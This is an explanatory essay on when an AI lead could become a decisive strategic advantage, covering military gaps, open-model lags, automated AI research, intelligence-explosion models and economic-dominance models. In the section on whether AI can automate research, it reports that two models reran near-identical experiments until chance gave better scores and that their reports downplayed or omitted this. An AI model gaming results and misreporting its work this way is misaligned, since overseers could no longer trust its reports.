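In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argues that a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but it lost over 3,000 tanks in the 100-hour ground war, while the coalition lost 31. If AI progress becomes explosive, Aschenbrenner thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

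Military technology would have to advance 20 to 30 times faster than normal for a one-year lead to match the Gulf War gap, and 80 to 120 times faster for a three-month lead to match it. Compressing a century of progress into a decade is only a tenfold acceleration, so the claim about months needs a far more extreme assumption than the claim about years. The Gulf War is also weak evidence about domination, because the coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

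Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would also overcome nuclear deterrence, by finding submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage by whether nuclear deterrence survives. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most ways, for instance by destroying their infrastructure with cyberattacks, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition.

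Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would let anyone gain such a lead. They expect a state that fears a rival's AI project to start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as coercing insiders into tampering with training data. If that failed, the state could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Moving a large data centre deep underground would be a poor defence because construction would take three to five times as long, giving rivals time to sabotage the project.

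If they are right, a lead is decisive only when it also protects the leader from sabotage, which raises the threshold considerably. But the prospect of a decisive lead could start a war long before anyone achieved that lead. Aschenbrenner agrees that rivals would be tempted to strike first.

Rivals may not notice the lead in time, however. Satellites can show them a data centre but not how good the AI inside it is. If a three-month lead were decisive and a developer kept its best model secret, a foreign government would have three months to discover the model, believe what it had found and act. Sabotage is also mainly an option for states. A competing company or a country's own citizens could do little to sabotage a developer that had pulled ahead.

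### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on August 29, 1949. For just over four years, the United States alone had the most powerful weapon ever made, but it did not come to dominate the world. It could not even win agreement to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have ended its monopoly by putting nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted.

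Defenders of the threshold can reply that the American advantage was never decisive. In 1948 the United States still had fewer than 100 bombs, most of about 20 kilotons, and would have had to deliver them in slow bombers past Soviet fighters and anti-aircraft guns. A reader of KatjaGrace's guide adds that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might only have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

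Another reply is that the United States could have dominated the world and chose not to. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured using or threatening a first strike while the monopoly lasted. Bostrom thinks the country may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, but that the moral, economic and human consequences of using it would have been almost unthinkable.

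These replies support the threshold in different ways. If the United States had too few bombs, it never crossed the threshold, and the case shows only that being first with a weapon is different from having enough of them. If the United States was unwilling to use its advantage, it did cross the threshold, and only its restraint kept the rest of the world safe. The evidence on bombs and bombers makes the first reply more convincing for 1945 to 1948, though the arsenal was growing. But if defenders of the threshold can choose whichever reply suits them, no historical case could count against it.

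The case does fit Kokotajlo's standard, under which a four-year lead at the ordinary pace of progress should not have been enough for decisive advantage. But it may be a poor guide to AI, because bombs took a long time to make, whereas a developer can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it controls almost at once. A lead in hacking or persuasion could therefore take effect quickly, though a lead in weapons design would still take effect only as fast as factories could build the weapons. Using an advantage could also become less harmful. Bostrom imagines a leader who can disarm every other country without killing anyone, and who would therefore have much less reason to hold back than President Truman did.

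### Current leads

Most recent measurements compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open model a public closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, but the measured lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

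Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla finds about 4.4 months, measured by task length. It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, which suggests the lag has grown, but Mozilla finds that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models.

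The measured lead also depends on what the tests cover. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, where the best open model is GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Aschenbrenner expects hacking to be one of the decisive abilities, so this figure may be more relevant than a general average. Whether developers can see the test questions matters too. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that open models look better than they are when their developers can prepare for the test.

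Because Kimi and GLM are Chinese and the leading closed models are American, these figures also serve as estimates of the American lead over China. By these estimates, the lead is about three months in general ability and six or seven months in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also reports Mozilla's estimate as a measure of how far China trails. In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that a leading Chinese model had matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release, so the gap appears to have narrowed considerably.

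The leading developer's lead over its nearest competitor is probably shorter than any of these, because the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026 were all closed. Progress would have to be almost 120 times faster than normal for a 93-day lead to equal 30 years of ordinary progress, and about 55 times faster for the lead in cybersecurity.

All these comparisons use released models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If one developer holds its best model back for six months while its rivals release theirs at once, its real lead is up to six months longer than it appears. A decisive lead would probably exist first in an unreleased model, where public tests cannot detect it. Theft could shorten a lead. A rival that stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have the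 same AI the next day, and the leader would keep only its advantage in chips and staff.

### The case for a democratic lead

Some of the people who take this threshold most seriously want a particular actor to cross it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. If that is true, the question is who will gain this power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed hope that democracies could turn superior AI into a durable advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991".

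Aschenbrenner, who makes the fullest case, argues that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police officers with machines that always obey. This would remove the risk of coups and revolts that has limited every earlier dictatorship. His preference for democracies depends on their ability to discover and correct mistakes, not on their having better values. That ability matters most when nobody knows what the right values are.

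A long lead would also give a developer time for safety work. A developer two years ahead could spend six months checking whether it could still control its AI and remain well ahead, while one with a two-month lead could not pause for such checks without risking its lead. Once its victory was certain, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept rules against the technology's spread.

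This is a serious argument, and people who want no one to have a decisive lead need to explain how they would prevent one. But the two years Aschenbrenner wants for safety fall within the one to three years he considers enough for military domination, so everyone else would have to trust the leader to keep its side of the deal. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would wait for the offer, because waiting would mean accepting years of growing weakness.

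An elected government would also have the obedient machines. Aschenbrenner admits that the temptation to crush dissent would be terrible and puts his hope in the American constitutional tradition. Amadori and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the winning state could stay stable internally.

A more modest aim would be a lead that is long enough for safety work but too short for conquest. Whether such a lead exists depends on the speed of progress. At the ordinary pace, a two-year lead is far below Kokotajlo's 30-year standard. At ten times that pace, it equals 20 years of ordinary progress, the low end of the Gulf War gap, and at 100 times, it equals 200. At 100 times the ordinary pace, even a six-month lead equals 50 years, so pausing a few months for safety tests would require a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

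## Sole possession of automated AI research

A short lead matters more when progress is fast, and AI progress would probably speed up a great deal if AI systems did the research themselves. Some analysts therefore place the threshold at the point where one actor's AI can do all the work of AI research and development and nobody else's can, instead of at a lead of a certain number of months.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that some analysts see AI that can automate AI research as a "critical threshold", because it might start a runaway loop in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that the first company to automate this research stands to gain a decisive advantage. The argument for treating sole possession as a danger threshold depends on both claims.

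### Writing code and doing research

AI research is fully automated only when all the human researchers could leave without slowing the work down. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes much of the company's code, but AI research also involves choosing which questions to study, designing experiments, allocating scarce chips, working out why a training run failed and judging whether a good result is real. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* breaks the job into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one, so a developer could score 5 on every coding task and still depend on its scientists for the others.

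Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher can finish at most twice as many projects, because the rest of each project takes as long as before.

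Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organisation METR points out that a strict bottleneck outside coding would also limit how much code people produce. With the same half-and-half split, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers now do less of the other work for each line of code, or that much of the extra code adds little.

### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets two conditions, either of which would put the company's models over its threshold for automated research. The first is that the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This means that overall capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects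 them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified when it revised the definition in April that making researchers twice as productive would not be enough.

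Anthropic recommends that any developer over this threshold make a strong argument that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should cover foreign states that might steal the models, insiders, including the chief executive, and dangerous goals in the AI itself. The threshold and the argument both concern the harm that one developer's models could do, and the threshold stays the same however many other companies have crossed it.

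OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also treats self-improvement as a property of the model. Its April 2025 version defined the critical level as either a superhuman research-scientist agent or generational improvements in models, sustained for several months, that each take a fifth of the time they took in 2024. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold in cybersecurity.

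Competitors do matter in an appendix to Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic thus treats sole possession as a reason to slow down, because its lead would give it time to do so. Keeping the promise would tend to end its sole possession sooner. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic would judge its own lead.

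### Where automation stands

In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own acceleration threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company already meets it, citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

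Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, explains why researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Compute growth has not accelerated, so all of the extra progress has to come from algorithms, which must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the speedup, which is a factor of four to nine. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve.

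The results are much less impressive when AI is tested working alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better technique for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting earlier methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced a technique that did not improve performance.

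Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports downplayed or omitted this. A human would therefore have to check everything they did. Two newer models that already knew of the human invention scored higher but still could not match it, so having good ideas is not the only difficulty. This was only one research task, though, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast.

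*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Many evaluations have found that agents make progress when success is easy to verify, but these evaluations cover only narrow tasks, so they are limited evidence of whether AI could do research as a whole.

Judgement seems to be the models' weak point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new round of METR's capability tests. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

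Newer models do, however, help considerably when they work with people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup from the change of model alone.

These findings are consistent with each other if AI makes researchers several times faster but still can't replace them. A developer could then meet Anthropic's test for acceleration well before its test for replacement. Only replacement counts as full automation, and no public evidence shows that any developer has reached it.

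### How a head start might grow

Suppose one developer's AI can replace its researchers. The developer can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. The copies find better algorithms, which make the next model more capable and let the same chips run more copies of it. This gives the developer more and better researchers, who improve the algorithms again. Rivals that still depend on people fall further behind every month and can't use discoveries that the leader keeps secret, so a lead of a few months grows until nobody can catch up.

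If progress keeps accelerating in this way without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes this from explosions that also depend on better chips or more of them. The software version matters most for sole possession, because a developer can run it inside data centres it already uses. An explosion that needed new chips would depend on manufacturers such as TSMC, which could also supply rivals.

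Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software quality doubles the work the AI researchers can do on the same chips. But total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for quality to double again, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

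Progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software quality. If the first doubling of software quality takes six months and *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and five take about 17 months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes six months, and five take 30 months. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and five take more than 15 years.

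In a 2025 follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Forethought used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, a range that includes cases with no explosion. It estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would fit more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into that time.

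Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI progress to become two to three times faster even if it doesn't keep accelerating. At that pace, if only one developer had automated research for a year, it would gain one to two years on its rivals. If it made ten years of progress in that year, it would gain nine. Nine years is well short of Kokotajlo's 30-year standard for decisive advantage, though ten years of AI progress at the current pace may change the world more than ten years of ordinary technological progress.

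### How long "sole" has to last

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides a model that can be used to show what different head starts are worth. The model measures capability from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Full automation of AI research would come somewhere in between. Compute doubles every six months, and with equal compute, research is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0. The leader takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and 18 months to reach 1. Gan took the 18-month figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as a scenario, not an estimate.

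After *t* months, the leader's capability *F* satisfies

1 − 10^(−*F*) = 0.9 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1) / (2^1.5 − 1).

The table applies Gan's equations to rivals that start one, three and nine months after the leader. In the middle columns, the rival follows the leader's exact path after that delay, so it also reaches each level of compute later. In the last two columns, the rival has as much compute as the leader at every date.

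| Rival's late start | Its capability when the leader reaches 1 | It reaches 1 later by | Its capability, with equal compute | It reaches 1 later by, with equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.75 | 1 month | 0.89 | 11 days |
| 3 months | 0.49 | 3 months | 0.71 | 5 weeks |
| 9 months | 0.18 | 9 months | 0.36 | 3.7 months |

A three-month delay leaves a rival on the same path less than halfway when the leader finishes. This result doesn't depend heavily on the assumption that the leader takes 18 months. With the other assumptions unchanged, the rival would be at 0.34 if the leader took nine months and at 0.58 if it took 36.

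If the developers have equal compute, a three-month head start leaves the leader as the only one at the top level for just five weeks, because the late starter begins with more chips than the leader had at the same stage. A developer's share of compute could therefore matter as much as when it automates its research.

At a capability of 1, a month of research achieves as much as ten months at the starting pace, given the same compute. A leader with a one-month lead gets ten months' worth of research before anyone else reaches that capability, and one with a nine-month lead gets seven and a half years' worth. A nine-month lead might well be dangerous, but a one-month lead would be dangerous mainly if the leader could use it to do something irreversible.

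A literal reading of "sole" also gives odd results. Suppose two developers automate their research in the same week and everyone else is nine months behind. Neither has sole possession, so neither has crossed the threshold, but a merger, or one government taking command of both, would immediately cross it without any technical progress. The leader's lead over the nearest actor able and willing to oppose it would be a better measure than the number of developers that have automated their research.

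Something like this two-developer case is plausible. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR's findings about Anthropic fit what both companies have been saying about their own progress.

### Too few chips for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. A developer that suddenly had a million automated researchers would still have the same data centres, and most of the new researchers might have to wait for computing time. If labour can't substitute for experiments at all, automating the labour barely speeds up progress.

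Davidson argues that events have already refuted this extreme view. Anthropic's research labour grew much faster than before while its compute grew no faster, yet progress still roughly doubled. A milder version remains plausible. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and compute matter equally, a hundred times as much labour makes research only ten times as fast, and the returns could fall further. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so nobody could discover them without more chips. Davidson therefore became much more confident that full automation is near, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

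METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

If a lack of experiments slowed automated research even mildly, sole possession would be a weaker threshold, because what the holder could do with that research would depend on how much compute it had. OpenAI used nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. If both had equally good AI researchers and Cotra's assumption held, OpenAI's research would be about 1.7 times as fast.

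### Leaks and secrecy

Sole possession could end early if the leader's knowledge spreads. Rivals learn from publications, the leader's products, staff they hire away and sometimes theft. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed one. Gan considers the extreme case in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, and concludes that no developer could then get ahead.

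The reply is that a leader with automated research would have strong reasons to stop the leaks. It could keep its best model for internal use, where rivals can't study it. Public models already give an incomplete picture. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raises an estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that this information would help its rivals and that it can keep the information from them.

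Security measures meant to prevent a catastrophe would also help a developer keep sole possession of automated AI research. Anthropic's policy calls for protection against the world's best-resourced attackers once AI can automate research. A developer that achieved this would make dangerous AI harder for criminals and hostile states to steal, but would also close off one of the quickest ways for anyone else to catch up.

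### Explosions that follow

A rival that can't copy the leader may still automate its own research a little later and have its own explosion. In Gan's model, a rival following the same path three months behind trails by 0.08 in capability when the leader is nine months in, and by 0.51 when the leader finishes at 1. If 1 is the highest capability that software can reach on the available chips, the rival catches up three months later. If there is no such ceiling, the leader stays ahead, but only by three months.

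A company that automates its AI research first gains time on its rivals only until they automate theirs too. Faster progress doesn't by itself add months to a lead. This is a serious problem for the claim that a short head start becomes a lasting gap.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that before its rivals caught up, the leader could use its superiority to buy up scarce chips, sabotage other developers' data centres or persuade its government to restrict those developers. Any of these might turn a three-month lead into a permanent one. But each depends on something other than research, such as money, access to rivals' systems or influence over officials, and other people could resist. A three-month lead could therefore be decisive or nearly useless depending on the leader, since it might be more than enough time for a cyberattack but far too little to win control of the chip supply.

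## A majority of world economic output

This threshold is half of world economic output. According to the argument for it, an actor above that level could keep growing faster than everyone else combined, until everyone else's share hardly mattered. A lead in AI research may last only months, but a leader might use it to build an economy that nobody can match, with factories, mines and power stations that last for decades.

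Nobody is near this threshold today. By Hadshar's figures, every company is below 1% of world output. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) charts the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October forecasts for 2026, which put the United States at $32.64 trillion of a $128 trillion total, or 25.5%, and China at $21.55 trillion, or 17%.

These shares use market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity also accounts for lower prices in poorer countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put world output at $223 trillion on that basis in April, which would make the American share about 15%. An actor could therefore hold a majority on one measure but not the other. Market rates better reflect what a country can buy abroad, such as chips, while purchasing power parity better reflects how many workers or soldiers it can pay at home.

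### An economy that speeds up as it grows

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size, so the American economy would stay eight times as large as Britain's. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more labour by building more chips and robots. The extra labour would produce more output, and growth would get faster and faster. Davidson's graphs use this equation:

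*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that is the same for every economy. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output would become infinite at *t* = 1/(*kY*₀). Infinite output is impossible, so the equation can only describe the period before growth runs into physical limits.

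Suppose a leader has 55% of world output and everyone else, trading as one bloc, has 45%. The leader's share rises to 76% when it has covered 90% of the time to its limit, and to 96% at 99%. If the leader starts out growing at 3% a year, its limit is 33 years away, so the first rise takes 30 years and the second takes about three. By then its economy is growing 300% a year. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on extreme growth near the end. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to account for nearly all of it, and that advanced technology might eventually allow doublings within weeks.

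### Why trade puts the line at half

The equation seems to favour whichever country is largest, even if it has only a quarter of world output. But smaller countries that trade with each other grow as if they were one economy, and together they may be larger than the leader. The results depend heavily on who trades with whom:

| Leader's opponents | Leader's share at the start | Share when the faster-growing side is 90% of the way to its limit | Share at 99% |
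|---|---|---|---|
| One trading bloc with 45% | 55% | 76% | 96% |
| One trading bloc with 49% | 51% | 58% | 84% |
| One trading bloc with 75% | 25% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Fifteen countries with 5% each that do not trade | 25% | 73% | 96% |

Half of world output is the critical share only if everyone outside the leader's economy trades freely, just as half of the world's compute is critical only if rivals pool all of theirs. A leader with 51% of world output also needs a much longer growth explosion to get far ahead than one with 55%.

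Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass 50% of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during its rise as an industrial power, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 70%. However, Britain is a weak precedent because its share grew from about 1% to 8% over four centuries. This shows that a small economy can become fairly large, but it doesn't show that a large one can outproduce the rest of the world combined.

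The United States and its allies may already have passed this threshold. Davidson puts their combined share of world output just above 50%, based on the essay's rough figures for each country. They have not outgrown the rest of the world, which is consistent with the argument, because growth is not yet accelerating in the way the equation requires and so a majority of output has no special effect. These countries also compete with each other and trade with outsiders.

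### Cutting off trade and guarding technology

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that the loss might be worth accepting. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with a majority of world output would still have a majority. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that preserved its lead. Once output doubles every year, or even every week, a country soon recovers from a temporary loss.

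This reply assumes that the break hurts both sides about equally. If the output of a leader with 55% fell to a third of its previous level while everyone else's fell to a half, the leader would have 45% of the total and lose its majority. The outcome would depend on which side had the machines and materials that the other could not replace.

Davidson finds a different objection more convincing, that countries can copy technology they did not invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods partly by adopting existing technology, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. A leader would find this copying hard to stop, because rivals can train their models on the outputs of any AI it sells and take apart any robot or phone they obtain.

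Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects American AI companies to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, whose factories would make the new robots. Each generation of robots could then build the next one there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by American companies, which would make the country poorer in the short term. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort. A small group that had seized power might make that effort. An American-led bloc might also do so to outgrow authoritarian countries, and export controls on chips are a first step in that direction.

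Copying might be too slow to help other countries. If progress is 100 times faster than usual, a machine that takes foreign engineers a year to reproduce will be behind by a century of ordinary progress when they finish. But those engineers can copy faster if they also have good AI. So the protection other countries get from diffusion depends on how far behind their AI is, or on whether the leader sells them its AI.

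Allies might also refuse to join such an effort for fear of being excluded later. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop part of the country from breaking away. But neither seems certain to work when a slim majority could gain almost everything by excluding the rest.

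Even a country that gained the lead might not keep it, because growth would slow once technology reached its limits, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If the leader had 90% of world output and took 90% of the solar system's resources, its temporary lead would become permanent. It is unclear whether other countries would allow this.

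### One company against the world

A company starts with less than 1% of world output, so it is much further from a majority than a country is. In Davidson's scenario, it first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else, and then has to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world before the monopoly ends. It could not simply buy that much, because the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital and even spending $1 trillion a year would make little difference.

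The company would need machines that build more machines. Davidson generously supposes that it starts with $1 trillion of them, more than the annual revenue of any company today, and has nine months left of its monopoly. If this capital doubles every month, it passes the rest of the world in the ninth month and reaches $512 trillion. If it doubles every two months, the company has only about $23 trillion when the monopoly ends. If it doubles every year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, the company has $1.7 trillion when the monopoly ends and would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion.

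Davidson initially bet against monthly doublings, but later added a note to the essay saying that this estimate was based on the wrong level of AI. It should have considered the AI the company would have after a software intelligence explosion, which would be far more capable and might design machines that grow much faster. Davidson now finds the scenario more plausible, but still unlikely overall.

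Governments are a large obstacle. Hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of mines, factories and power plants would have to be built on some country's territory, where officials could see the construction. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene, because factories that can make robots can probably make weapons.

### A model of widening gaps

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, studies the related question of when an early lead in AI keeps growing by itself. Its model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower, which may be countries or blocs, in AI technology, in how widely they deploy AI and in hardware. In the model, these gaps determine the difference in income per person.

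While hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, two equations govern the first two gaps:

change in technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *b* × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = *c* × technology gap + *d* × deployment gap

If *a* is positive, better AI directly helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. If *a* and *d* are both negative, each gap would shrink on its own, because the follower copies the leader's technology and catches up in using it. The gaps can still widen together through a "development flywheel", in which using AI produces data that improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. This happens when *b* × *c* is greater than *a* × *d*. For example, if *a* and *d* are both −0.2, the gaps widen when *b* and *c* are both above 0.2.

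The leader in AI earns more, spends the extra income on chips and data centres, deploys more AI, learns from using it and earns still more. A shortage of hardware slows this cycle but can also protect the leader, because a poorer follower may never be able to afford enough hardware to catch up, even if it can copy the technology.

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of parameters, varying the length of the head start from three months to two years. The benchmark was a gap in income per person that reached 100-fold within 20 years and was still widening. Between 39% and 62% of runs met it, depending on the head start and how quickly investment adjusted. Lowering the benchmark to 50-fold would raise the share of runs that met it by only about one percentage point.

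The percentages depend on which values Sytsma chose to sample, so they are not probabilities. The model drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of runs had a positive value and therefore some form of intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the benchmark, 1,942 had an explosion. Roughly 78% of runs with an explosion reached it, compared with about 5% of the rest. Of the 82 others that reached it, 80 did so through reinvestment in hardware and two through the flywheel, which usually runs short of chips first.

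The upper limit of 0.5 is a rough guess. It assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that the leader alone keeps a quarter of the extra speed. A reader who doubts that AI research will accelerate sharply therefore has more reason to trust the 5% figure than the headline result.

A widening gap can still be small. In about 28% of all runs, the leader was still pulling ahead after 20 years but had not reached the 100-fold benchmark. In those runs, its income per person at that point was on average only 30% higher than the follower's.

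The benchmark also differs from a majority of world output because it measures income per person. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and produces roughly eight times as much per person as everyone else. It would produce half of world output if that ratio rose to 24, and 81% if it rose to 100. A country with 0.1% of the world's people would produce only 9% of world output at a ratio of 100. A bloc with half of the world's people would produce a majority if it were even slightly richer per person than the rest.

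### Responding early or late

Sytsma also tested how a follower could respond once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and new infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20, counting only runs that would otherwise have reached one.

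| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

With an explosion under way, even strong denial usually only delayed the outcome, by a little over a year on average. Strong denial worked about 25% of the time if the follower acted much earlier. An explosion also left less time to act. Sytsma's own summary of the report gives a median of about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap through an explosion and 14.5 years without one.

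Sytsma concludes that weak action taken early does more than strong action taken late. This fits the runs with an explosion better than those without one, where strong denial worked about as well at somewhat later starting points and succeeded three times as often as weak denial. The model also assumes that the follower can carry out these policies, but a country with a fifth of the leader's income per person might not control any part of the chip supply chain.

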